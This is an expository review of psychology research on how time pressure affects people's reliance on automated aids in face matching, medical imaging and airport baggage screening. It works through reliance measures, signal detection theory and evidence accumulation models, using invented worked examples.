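# Time pressure and reliance on automated aids in face matching, medicine and baggage screening

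## The three tasks and how reliance is measured

An automated aid examines a case and recommends an answer, but a person makes the final decision. That person relies on the aid when its recommendation determines the decision, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Some officials who check identity documents see a facial recognition result. Radiologists read mammograms that software has already labelled, and airport screeners look at X-rays on which software has drawn a frame around a suspicious object. Much of this work is done in a hurry, and psychologists have asked whether time pressure makes people rely on aids more.

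In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) reviewed earlier experiments on a medical search task and on luggage screening before running their own on face matching. They wrote that, together, such studies show the broad applicability of human–computer teaming and how time pressure "can influence" reliance on automated aids.

That wording is cautious, but others now treat the point as settled. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, cite the face-matching paper among seven sources of "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, and they use the effect to test a new measure of reliance. They gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with AI tools, then computed the fraction of working steps that the tools had saved. It was 0.451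 with one hour and 0.308 with four. Because they expect reliance to rise under pressure, they count this result in favour of their measure and against older measures that showed no significant difference. The reasoning holds only if the effect carries over to programming. If it doesn't, the older measures may have been right.

### One decision in each task

In one-to-one face matching, a person sees two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The aid makes the same comparison by computing a similarity value and checking it against a threshold. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues first gave their own answer on a six-point scale from "definitely same" to "definitely different". They then saw that answer next to the system's answer, "same" or "different", and answered again. Only the second answer counted. The aid gave no reasons, but participants knew that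 it was right 92.3% of the time.

A person reading a medical image decides whether it contains an abnormality. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied German breast screening with 119 radiologists and more than 460,000 women. The software labelled scans as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, so radiologists had no recommendation to follow on the rest. Laboratory tasks can differ greatly from this. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, which Hua and colleagues cite as evidence about medicine, Rieger and Manzey had participants search a simulated medical image for target letters rather than lesions.

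Baggage screeners decide whether an X-ray shows a prohibited item. In practice they clear or reject the bag, and they may reject it without having identified anything, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* points out. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes airport systems that indicate possible explosives and leave the decision to the screener. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues used a simulation with students in which the aid either put a red frame around the suspicious object and the word "Target" above the image, or showed a green "No target". In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) coloured the border of the whole image red or green, so a red border indicated a threat but not its location.

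The experiments also differ in when participants saw the aid's recommendation. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey showed it before the bag appeared, which is known as advice-first. The face-matching experiment was judgment-first, meaning that participants committed to an answer before they saw the aid's answer.

### Three ways to hurry someone

Hua and colleagues limited viewing time by showing each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then let participants take as long as they liked to respond. The faces did not reappear, so participants who disagreed with the aid could check its answer only against their memory.

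A response deadline limits the time to answer but leaves the material available. Rieger and colleagues allowed 5 or 10 seconds per bag, with a countdown in the corner of the screen, and told participants that a missing answer would count as "no threat". Under this rule, a participant who runs out of time on a bag that the aid has cleared will appear to have followed the aid.

With a time budget, people have a fixed amount of time for a whole block of cases and can divide it unevenly. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) used one in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, where participants matched faces without an aid. A row of person icons represented the queue, and a gauge with a green and a red zone showed participants whether they were on track for an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. They could spend longer on one pair if they made up the time later. Fysh and Bindemann (2017),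 in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, compare this to passport control, where British officers aim to process 95% of European passengers within 25 minutes of their joining the queue. If people also had an aid, they could accept its answer on one pair to save time for the next.

Experimenters can also time the whole session and each item within it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using two on-screen timers during a series of logic puzzles.

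A time limit, whatever its form, may not hurry anyone. When Bindemann and colleagues allowed an average of 10 seconds per pair at the start of the session, even the slowest participant took only 4.0 seconds on average. Hua and colleagues report that people with no time limit typically match faces in 5 to 6 seconds, so their own 10-second display created hardly any pressure and their 5-second display was close to a normal pace. "High" pressure meant 2 seconds for two faces in their experiment and 5 seconds for a cluttered bag in the luggage experiment. It isn't obvious which condition is harsher.

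### Counting reliance

Suppose a screener inspects 100 bags, 50 of which contain a prohibited item, and judges whether each bag contains one before seeing the aid's recommendation. The counts below are invented.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screener's first answer right | 64 | 6 |
| Screener's first answer wrong | 26 | 4 |

The screener's first answer is right on 70 bags, so unaided accuracy is 70%. Aid-alone accuracy, the score of someone who always followed the aid, is 90%, and the remaining 10 bags are aid errors. Screener and aid disagree on 32 bags. (With only two possible answers, they agree on the four bags where both are wrong.)

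If the screener switches to the aid's answer in half of the disagreements (13 of the 26 where the aid is right and 3 of the 6 where it is wrong), assisted accuracy becomes 70 + 13 − 3 = 80%. The switch rate, the share of all cases in which the person changes a first answer after seeing the aid's, is 16%. The adoption share, the share of disagreements that end with the aid's answer, is 16 out of 32, or 50%. The three harmful switches are instances of automation bias, which means following a wrong recommendation when one would have been right without it, or missing a problem that the aid did not flag.

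Researchers use other names for these quantities. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls the adoption share the "reliance level", defined as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human's own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the adoption share the "switch fraction", which is easily confused with the switch rate. The "identification decision change" in the face-matching experiment is a switch rate, because it counts changes over all trials.

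*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from medical diagnosis, deepfake detection and other tasks. When people disagreed with the aid, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. That gives an adoption share of roughly 29%, so the imaginary screener adopts the aid's answer more often than most people do.

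Assisted accuracy cannot replace these measures. Two colleagues with exactly the same first answers could reach the same score as the first screener by switching on different numbers of bags. One switches on only 10, correctly each time, and scores 70 + 10 = 80%. The other switches on 22, correctly on 16 and wrongly on all 6 of the aid's contestable errors, and scores 70 + 16 − 6 = 80%. Their adoption shares are 31% and 69%, compared with 50% for the first screener.

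Assisted accuracy combines how often a person follows the aid with how well the person chooses when to follow it. Guo and colleagues separate the two by imagining an ideal decision-maker who follows the aid exactly as often as the real person does, but on the best-chosen cases. The gap between that ideal and the real person is the loss from poor discrimination. The loss from misplaced reliance is what the ideal decision-maker could still gain by following the aid more or less often.

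*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why following correct advice and overriding wrong advice should be measured separately. It tested four ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. The combined share of trials on which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% under the plainest presentation to 66.9% under the fullest. This rise occurred only because participants followed the advice more often, not because they became better at judging when it was right. Across all conditions, they overrode correct advice on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they would have done better by always following the advice.

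### What haste does to the measures

If the imaginary screener is hurried and gets only 60 first answers right, disagreements with the aid rise from 32 to 42. The aid is as good as before, and 4 of its 10 errors still coincide with the screener's, so the increase comes entirely from the screener's extra mistakes. If the screener again switches to the aid's answer in half of the disagreements, 18 switches are right and 3 are wrong. Assisted accuracy is then 75%. The gain from the aid has grown from 10 points to 15 and the switch rate has risen from 16% to 21%, although the adoption share is unchanged.

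A third measure, the "agreement fraction", moves in the opposite direction, falling from 84% to 79%. *Knowing About Knowing* defines it as the share of all final decisions that match the system's. A person who consistently gives way half the time can therefore appear to rely on the system more, the same amount or less, depending on the measure. This matters for the face-matching result. Hua and colleagues found more switching when the faces vanished sooner, but acknowledge that participants had more opportunity to switch because their first answers were worse.

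Reliance is harder to measure in advice-first experiments because the person gives no initial answer to compare with the final one. Researchers can compare decisions made with and without the aid, or record how much of the image a person inspects. They can also count how often the person agrees with the aid, but that count includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without it. For the unhurried screener, these cases account for 68 of the 84 agreements.

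Some tasks do not have a yes-or-no answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, measures reliance by how far a person's estimate moves towards the aid's. This measure does not convert into a switch rate.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Accuracy also hides which kind of mistake people make. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, assumes that each case produces some strength of evidence in the observer's mind, who answers "yes" when it exceeds an internal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the observer tells the two kinds of case apart. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. Chavaillaz and colleagues compute them as

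d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit is a prohibited item that the screener reports, and a false alarm is a report on a harmless bag.

Suppose the unhurried screener, before seeing the aid, reports 35 of the 50 prohibited items and stops 15 of the 50 harmless bags. Then d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. A more suspicious colleague reports 42 items but stops 24 harmless bags. Sensitivity is practically the same, with a d′ of 1.04, but c is lower at −0.47 because this colleague needs less evidence to call something a threat.

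An aid can shift people's criterion without improving their perception. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people". Each pair appeared with both labels, to different volunteers, so the labels carried no information. Volunteers told the pairs apart equally well with and without labels, but their criterion shifted by a full step on a seven-point scale in the direction of the label. If the labels had been right nine times out of ten, the same shift would have produced more hits and fewer false alarms, and d′ calculated over all the pairs would have risen without anyone seeing the faces any better. A rise in d′ with an aid is therefore weak evidence that the aid has improved perception.

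Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often use "reliance" more narrowly. Following Meyer (2001), Chavaillaz and colleagues use "compliance" for answering "target" when the aid signals one and "reliance" for answering "no target" when it signals none. By these definitions, a screener can be high on compliance and low on reliance. In the broader sense, both are reliance, because the aid's recommendation may determine the person's answer in either case. Both rates also have the same weakness as the agreement fraction, because they count answers that the person would have given without help.

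### What it would mean for a finding to transfer

The weakest claim of transfer is that time pressure makes people rely more on the aid in face matching, medicine and baggage screening. Testing even this claim requires measures that record the same behaviour in the same way, and the switch rate and the agreement fraction do not.

Comparing the size of the effect across tasks also requires knowing how often people disagree with the aid. A five-point rise in the switch rate is large if they disagree on a tenth of cases and modest if they disagree on half. The time pressure would have to be comparable too, and 2 seconds for a pair of faces has no obvious equivalent in baggage screening.

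The strongest claim is that haste works through the same mechanism in each task. The hurried screener above switched more often only because there were more first mistakes to correct. Someone else might switch more because haste made them more likely to accept the aid's answer in any given disagreement. Both mechanisms could produce the same switch rate. But if the extra mistakes are the cause, clearer images or better training that kept first answers accurate under pressure would make the effect disappear. If haste makes people more willing to defer to the aid, the adoption share would stay high even then, and hurried people would still accept more of the aid's errors.

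## Theories of why haste might raise reliance

Making more mistakes in first answers can by itself raise the switch rate, as it did for the hurried screener. A psychological explanation has to account for any remaining increase.

### What extra mistakes do on their own

In a task with two possible answers, let h be a person's unaided accuracy, a the aid-alone accuracy and s the adoption share. Suppose the person gives way in the same share of disagreements whether the aid is right or wrong. Switching gains a correct answer where only the aid was right and loses one where only the person was. The first group of cases always exceeds the second by a − h, because the cases that both get right cancel out. Therefore

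assisted accuracy = h + s(a − h)

If an aid is right 90% of the time and s is 0.5, someone who gets 80% right alone gets 85% right with the aid. If haste cuts unaided accuracy to 70%, assisted accuracy is 80%, and the gain from the aid doubles from 5 points to 10.

The switch rate also depends on how often the person and the aid disagree. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly one of them is right is h(1 − a) + a(1 − h), so they disagree on 26% of all cases without haste and 34% with it. The person switches in half of these disagreements in both conditions, so the switch rate rises from 13% to 17% even though the person is no more willing to accept advice.

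The aid also appears to protect people from the effects of time pressure. In the example, unaided accuracy drops by 10 points and assisted accuracy by only 5, simply because people adopt the aid's answer in half of their disagreements with it, and the aid is just as accurate when they are rushed.

The aid is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. Without haste, the person independently makes the same mistake in 2 of those cases and switches from a right answer to the aid's wrong one in 4, so 6 of the aid's errors remain in the final answers. With haste, the person makes the same mistake in 3 cases and switches in 3.5, so 6.5 errors remain. Haste therefore leaves slightly more of the aid's errors in the final answers, even though harmful switches become slightly rarer because the person has fewer right answers to give up.

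The assumption that s is the same for right and wrong advice doesn't quite hold for real people. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people gave way to right advice more often (34%) than to wrong advice (20%). With those rates in the example, the gain grows from 4.5 points to 7.8. The overall adoption share also rises, from 29.7% to 31.1%, although neither rate has changed, because the aid is right in most of the extra disagreements. So a small rise in the adoption share can occur even when people are no more willing to accept advice, and researchers have to look at right and wrong advice separately to tell whether willingness has changed.

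### How much reliance would be best

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with several rules for combining two opinions. The simplest rules fix s, the share of disagreements in which the person gives way to the aid. Settling every disagreement by coin flip gives an s of 0.5. Under probability matching, s equals the aid's accuracy, so a person gives way to a 90% accurate aid in 90% of disagreements. Following the more accurate party gives an s of 1 if that is the aid and 0 if it isn't. All of these rules work with an aid that gives only a yes or no.

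Ideal weighting needs more from the aid, which has to report how strong its evidence is. The person then averages that evidence with their own, giving more weight to whichever source has the higher sensitivity. If the two sources are independent,

team d′ = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

Nobody can reach this level with a yes-or-no aid. The best available strategy is to shift the response criterion, requiring less evidence for the answer the aid recommends and more for the other. Bartlett and McCarley call this the contingent criterion model. If the aid is right 90% of the time and the two kinds of case are equally common, the rules give the following team accuracies.

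| Rule | What the aid must supply | Person 80% accurate alone | Person 70% accurate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Yes or no | 85% | 80% |
| Probability matching | Yes or no | 89% | 88% |
| Following the better party | Yes or no | 90% | 90% |
| Best criterion shift | Yes or no | 92% | 90% |
| Ideal weighting | Graded evidence | 94% | 92% |

Bartlett and McCarley's participants judged whether a speckled image was mostly orange or mostly blue, and saw the recommendation of a 93% accurate aid before each image. Over three experiments, the aid raised their sensitivity (d′) by an average of 0.54. Their aided d′ would have been a full point higher if they had ideally weighted their own judgments and the aid's, and 0.29 higher if they had always followed whichever was more accurate. They did better than if they had flipped a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed. Their results were closest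 to probability matching, in which people follow an aid about as often as it is right. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, but this helped participants no more than a bare "orange" or "blue". They seem to have ignored the number, perhaps to save effort.

The resemblance to probability matching was probably a coincidence, because the participants' criterion shifts were much smaller than that rule implies. Two other models fitted the data about equally well. In one, each person defers at a fixed rate, and these rates are spread almost evenly from never to always. In the other, people shift their criterion in the direction of the advice, but only about half as far as they should. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the criterion-shift model, mainly because they find it implausible that people would have no common tendency.

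These models imply different effects of time pressure. People who defer at a fixed rate override the aid as often when guessing as when sure, so weaker evidence would not make them defer more. If people instead shift a criterion, they override the aid when their own evidence is strong, and they will defer more often if haste weakens that evidence.

An ideal decision-maker would also defer more to the aid as their own accuracy fell, and to a greater degree. With a 90% accurate aid, the best criterion shift is ln 9 ÷ d′, where d′ is the person's own sensitivity. As unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.05 and the best shift grows from 1.31 to 2.10. The ideal adoption share then rises from 82% to 97%, and the share of the aid's errors that remain in the final answers rises from 68% to 94%. A hurried person who defers more and accepts more of the aid's errors may therefore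 be using the aid better than before. Since people usually make too little use of accurate aids, some extra deference would bring them closer to the ideal.

### How advice enters a decision

The benchmarks describe how often people end up right, but they leave out time. Evidence accumulation models include it by treating a decision as a race between the possible answers. Each answer has a running total of evidence that starts at a low, random level, so one answer may start slightly ahead by chance. Each total then grows at a steady rate, usually faster for the answer that the material supports, though the rates vary from case to case. The first total to reach a threshold determines the answer. The response time is the length of the race plus the time needed to take in the material and press a key.

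A high threshold for how much evidence is needed before answering makes people slow and accurate. With a low threshold, they answer sooner and are more likely to choose an option that is ahead early on by chance. Researchers fit the thresholds and the rates at which evidence accumulates to all the answers and response times together, which lets them distinguish someone who settled for less evidence from someone who processed it poorly.

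In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied such a model to simulated air traffic control. Each of 24 participants made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Without the aid, participants were right 89% of the time. Correct advice raised this to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Correct advice did not make participants faster, but when they correctly rejected wrong advice, they took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 seconds on matching cases without the aid.

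Advice could produce this pattern by speeding up the accumulation of evidence for the recommended answer (excitation) or by slowing it for the opposite answer (inhibition). The researchers found mostly inhibition, with an estimated effect 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 to 3 for excitation. The aid barely changed the thresholds. Strong excitation would let participants answer from the advice alone, but inhibition can't trigger an answer by itself, so they still had to gather evidence from the screen before they could agree with the aid.

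The set-up encouraged this caution. The penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting right advice, and although participants didn't know the exact ratio, they knew from the instructions that the first kind of mistake carried a far larger penalty. The aid was also no better at the task than they were. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compared aids of 75% and 95% reliability in the same kind of task. Participants treated the weaker aid mainly as an advisor but accumulated evidence directly from the stronger one's advice, and those who did this more also trusted the aid more. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), people generally rely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation when it is better. Haste could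 cause this change by making people worse at the task while the aid stays the same.

### What a lower threshold would do

People who face a deadline decide on less evidence. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of driving, air traffic control, maritime surveillance and the inspection of fingerprints and medical images. Every study that increased time pressure found lower evidence thresholds, whether the pressure came from tighter deadlines, a faster stream of cases or an instruction to be quick. In one surveillance task, people with tighter deadlines also took in more information per second but distinguished less well between right and wrong answers.

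A lower threshold could strengthen or weaken the influence of advice, depending on how the advice enters the race. If advice gives the recommended answer a head start of fixed size, that head start covers a larger share of the distance to a lower threshold. If advice instead changes the rates at which evidence accumulates, as inhibition and excitation do, the change has less time to take effect.

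The diffusion model, a close relative of the race model, makes it easy to calculate how the effect of a head start differs from that of a change in rate. It has a single tally that drifts up or down between two boundaries, one for each answer. If the tally drifts towards the right answer at a rate of 1, with random noise of 1, between boundaries at +1 and −1, a head start of 0.3 towards that answer raises accuracy about as much as increasing the rate by 0.4. If the boundaries are half as far away, the head start raises accuracy more.

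| | Usual threshold | Half the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 88% | 73% |
| Head start, right advice | 94% | 92% |
| Head start, wrong advice | 77% | 38% |
| Changed rate, right advice | 94% | 80% |
| Changed rate, wrong advice | 77% | 65% |

If advice works as a head start, haste does almost no harm when the aid is right but a great deal when it is wrong. With an aid that is right nine times in ten, haste raises the adoption share from 34% to 66%, measured against the answers people would have given alone. If advice instead changes the rates at which evidence accumulates, haste lowers the share from 34% to 23%. Whether a lower threshold increases reliance therefore depends on how advice works.

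Experiments have tested this only in part. Strickland and colleagues gave everyone the same 8-second limit, and hardly anyone needed the full time, so they could not observe the effect of a tighter limit. They also tested a version of their model in which advice acts like a head start, and found no support for it. But Boag and colleagues describe a medical image task in which a cue that was 65% reliable shifted people's bias towards the cued diagnosis, as a head start would.

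The most direct test is a master's thesis, Van Rossum's *Under Pressure* (2025), in which 74 participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with and without time pressure, after receiving advice that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from a human expert. Advice mainly shifted the starting point towards agreement, and this shift was stronger under time pressure. That fits the head-start account, but the effect of pressure varied with the source and accuracy of the advice. With enough time, participants leaned against the less accurate AI advice. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make them rely more on the more accurate AI advice. With human advisors, pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

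Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, offer a possible reason why time pressure reduced aversion to algorithmic advice. Their participants looked for fractures in X-rays and required more evidence before deciding when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. A deadline may leave no time for this extra caution. If so, haste would remove a reluctance specific to machines and have little effect on people who never had it.

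Research on distraction also suggests that haste can either strengthen or weaken the influence of misleading information. In the Simon task, people have to ignore where a stimulus appears, and in the Eriksen task they have to ignore the items next to it. *The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs* reports that an emphasis on speed increased the slowing caused by misleading information in the Simon task and reduced it in the Eriksen task. It attributes this difference to the misleading information taking effect at different moments in the two tasks. By analogy, a red border that appears before the bag does might have more influence under a deadline, while a recommendation that takes time to read might have less.

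None of this applies well to the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues. Their participants saw the faces only briefly but could take as long as they liked to answer, so no deadline would make them lower a threshold. The short display instead left them with less evidence. A response deadline would affect disagreement with the aid most. In the air traffic task, overriding a wrong recommendation took almost half a second longer than giving the same answer unaided, so a tight enough limit would cut off some of those answers. Boag and colleagues warn that such responses may become unacceptably slow under high time pressure.

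### Stopping the search early

Matching two faces or judging two aircraft requires little searching. In a medical image or a packed bag, the target may be anywhere, and a person who has found nothing must decide when to stop looking. Advice can change that decision before the person forms an opinion about the case.

Haste may raise reliance because a "clear" recommendation from an aid makes it more reasonable to stop searching early. Suppose that half of all images contain a target, that a person would notice it on looking at the right spot, and that they have searched half of the image without finding one. Without an aid, the chance that the image contains a target is still one in three, so stopping would be reckless. If an aid that is 90% accurate has called the image clear, the chance is only about 5%, and stopping is fairly sensible, particularly for someone in a hurry. However, when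 the aid has missed a target, the person will probably miss it too.

When an aid marks a location, the person can check the marked object quickly and reject a wrong mark, but may not look for a second item elsewhere. If the aid only signals that the image contains a target, as the red border did in the baggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the person still has to find it.

The benefit of stopping early also depends on the form of the time limit. When people have a time budget for the whole set of images, they can use the seconds saved on a "clear" image for harder ones, but when each image has a fixed limit, stopping early saves only effort.

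Hua and colleagues cite a medical search experiment in which hurried people with an aid searched less. Reduced searching can't explain their own result, however, because the faces had already disappeared by the time the recommendation appeared.

### Less confidence

Hurried people may also defer to an aid because they trust their own answer less. They know they had only a short look, while the aid's accuracy stays the same. If so, reliance should depend on trust in the aid relative to confidence in oneself. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people with higher relative trust gained more from a face-matching aid, although those who said they trusted the aid also seemed to endorse more of its errors.

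In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants switched more often when they were less confident in their answer. When the aid was right, they switched on 30% of the answers they had called a guess, 16% of those called probable and 6.7% of those called definite. When it was wrong, the figures were 33%, 15% and 6.7%. Part of this gap arises because 43% of guesses were wrong, compared with 26% of definite answers, but that difference is too small to explain a more than fourfold gap in switching. People who deferred at a fixed rate would not show this pattern, which fits Bartlett and McCarley's criterion shift much better.

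Lower confidence can explain the effect of haste only if haste lowers confidence, and there is little evidence that it does. Hua and colleagues found the confidence data "relatively similar" in all three time conditions and pooled them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study in which participants made estimates from pathology images, reliance rose under time pressure from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. These simple averages, over 280 estimates in each condition, make it unlikely that a general loss of confidence caused the rise in reliance, but they can't exclude a shift in confidence among the hardest cases.

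### Falling back on a simple rule

Psychologists studied how people cope with time pressure long before automated aids became common. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews this research. Some people speed up and try to do everything they would have done anyway, and a few ignore the deadline. Others filter, attending to the most important information and dropping the rest. People may also stop weighing pros and cons and instead use a rule based on one good cue, or fall back on habit.

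Each response affects reliance on an aid differently. Speeding up produces more mistakes, with the arithmetic consequences already described. Filtering and single-cue rules could lead people to consider only the aid. If someone knows that the aid is right 92% of the time and that their own hurried glance is far less reliable, the aid is the best single cue. Their adoption share would then approach 100%, and they would accept nearly all of the aid's errors.

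But filtering could also lead people to ignore the aid. A recommendation takes time to read and compare, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants ignored part of what their aid displayed even without a deadline. Habit might also reduce reliance, because experienced screeners are used to inspecting the bag. Haste could therefore make professionals rely on the aid less in the same conditions where students rely on it more.

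According to Maule and Summers, people who filter more tend to speed up less, which suggests that individuals favour one way of coping, a pattern that an average can hide. *Is it auto or manual?* describes experiments in which people judged the direction of moving dots with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Response times revealed at least two groups, one that quickly agreed with the algorithm and another that worked to combine its recommendation with what they saw. If haste moved some people from the second group to the first, the average adoption share would rise even though most individuals had not changed. Researchers could detect this from each person's adoption share, but few reports of averages allow this check.

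The same experiments varied how long participants had to wait for the recommendation. When it loaded after 1.8 seconds instead of 2.8, participants looked at it more often but also disagreed with it more often. Consulting an aid and following it are separate decisions, and delays may affect them differently.

### Greater consistency

In *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012), Rice and Trafimow propose that haste can help by making people more consistent. Someone with plenty of time may follow the aid on one case and overrule it on a nearly identical one. Under pressure, the same person may adopt a simple rule and stick to it.

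People can be consistent without relying on the aid. If a person sees the same disagreement with the aid twice and defers with probability s each time, the two decisions match with probability s² + (1 − s)². That is 50% for someone who defers half the time, 82% for someone who defers nine times in ten, and 100% for someone who always or never defers. Researchers can tell whether haste has made people more consistent only by repeating cases, which most experiments on reliance don't do.

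Under this account, haste can improve assisted accuracy, which extra mistakes alone cannot do. As long as s stays constant and below 1, assisted accuracy must fall whenever unaided accuracy falls. But if the unhurried person in the first example defers half the time and scores 85%, the hurried one would score 90% by always following the aid. An experiment in which haste improved assisted accuracy would therefore show that people had changed how they used the aid.

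### What each mechanism predicts

The table lists what should happen as time pressure increases if the aid is more accurate than the person. "Aid errors accepted" is the share of the aid's errors that remain in the person's final answers. In advice-first experiments, researchers have to estimate the switch rate and the adoption share from comparable cases judged without the aid.

| Mechanism | Switch rate | Adoption share | Aid errors accepted | Amount searched |
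|---|---|---|---|---|
| More first mistakes, same readiness to defer | Rises | Constant, or a slight rise if people partly recognise wrong advice | Slight rise | No prediction beyond the time limit itself |
| Lower threshold, advice as a head start | Rises | Rises | Sharp rise | Falls with or without the aid |
| Lower threshold, advice as a change in rates | Almost constant | Falls | Rises, but no more than the person's unaided errors | Falls with or without the aid |
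| Earlier end of search | Rises after "clear" | Rises after "clear" | More targets missed after a wrong "clear" | Falls more with the aid, mainly after "clear" |
| Less confidence | Rises | Rises, mostly on uncertain cases | Rises, mostly on uncertain cases | No change needed |
| Simple rule of following the aid | Sharp rise among those who adopt it | Approaches 100% among those who adopt it | Approaches 100% among those who adopt it | Little or none |
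| Greater consistency | Depends on the rule | Moves towards 0% or 100% | Moves in the same direction as the adoption share | Depends on the rule |

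## Experiments on target search and baggage X-rays

The idea that time pressure makes people rely more on an aid goes back to experiments that the psychologist Stephen Rice and several colleagues published between 2008 and 2013. Participants searched for targets in simulated drone surveillance, with advice from an automated aid. The title of the first paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), states the result.

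A year later, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the time available and the reliability of the aid. Participants with less time depended more on the aid. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made their performance worse when the aid was unreliable.

The improvement is good evidence that people changed how they used the aid, because someone who still deferred to it in the same share of disagreements would have scored lower. The decline with the unreliable aid is much weaker evidence, because time pressure could cause it without making people defer more often. Suppose an aid is right 60% of the time, and a person who is right 85% of the time alone defers to it in 30% of disagreements. Their assisted accuracy is 77.5%. If time pressure cuts their unaided accuracy to 70% and nothing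 else changes, assisted accuracy drops to 67%. If they also start deferring in half of all disagreements, it drops to 65%, so greater dependence accounts for only 2 of the 12.5 points lost.

Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarise another early experiment, by Rice and Keller. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. People can match the aid by always following it, but to do better they must override it in some of the cases where it is wrong. At least some hurried participants were therefore still making their own judgements.

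### Does the habit last?

In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) studied what happens after time pressure ends. They gave 72 students an aid that was right 95% of the time and had them do the task in two sessions. Some students were under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither, some only in the first and some only in the second. Those who started under pressure did equally well in the second session whether or not they were still under pressure. These students had found that complying with the aid worked well, and they kept complying when they had time to overrule it.

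The effects of haste on a single decision do not easily explain that. A person with more time sees more of the image and can demand more evidence before answering, so any extra reliance caused by a poor look or a low threshold should have vanished in the second session. The equal scores support the same conclusion. Assisted accuracy stops depending on unaided accuracy only when the adoption share reaches 100%, so if extra time made no difference to the score, these students were probably following the aid nearly always.

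Time pressure may have led students to follow an aid that they would otherwise have second-guessed, and so to discover how good it was. If so, the lasting change comes from experience with an excellent aid, and people could learn the same thing without a deadline if someone showed them the aid's record. Reliance picked up during a busy hour could also persist into a quiet one, which is welcome when the aid is 95% reliable. The retention study did not test whether people would unlearn the habit as easily if the aid got worse.

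### Easy and difficult targets

Tunstall and Rice also varied how difficult the target was to find, and time pressure helped less when targets were easy. This is expected if time pressure helps only by stopping people from overruling an aid that is more accurate than they are. For example, an aid might be right 95% of the time, and a person might normally defer to it in half of their disagreements. If the targets are difficult and the person alone is right 75% of the time, always following the aid would raise their score from 85% to 95%. If the targets are easy and the person alone is right 94% of the time, it would raise their score only from 94.5% to 95%.

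The effect on performance in the aerial studies therefore depends on how much the aid outperforms the person. This matters for baggage screening, where experimenters have often used aids that were hardly better than their users.

### How much unhurried screeners leave unused

Haste can improve results only if people with plenty of time make too little use of the aid, as they do in simulated baggage screening. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) repeated Bartlett and McCarley's comparison with X-rays instead of speckled images. Participants decided whether coloured images of bags contained a knife, with and without a 93% reliable aid that gave its diagnosis as text.

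Their performance was closest to that of someone who flips a coin whenever they disagree with the aid, which was the worst of the strategies compared. People had done clearly better than that with the speckled images. Over three experiments, Boskemper and colleagues varied factors including when the diagnosis appeared relative to the image and how often a bag contained a knife, but performance stayed about the same.

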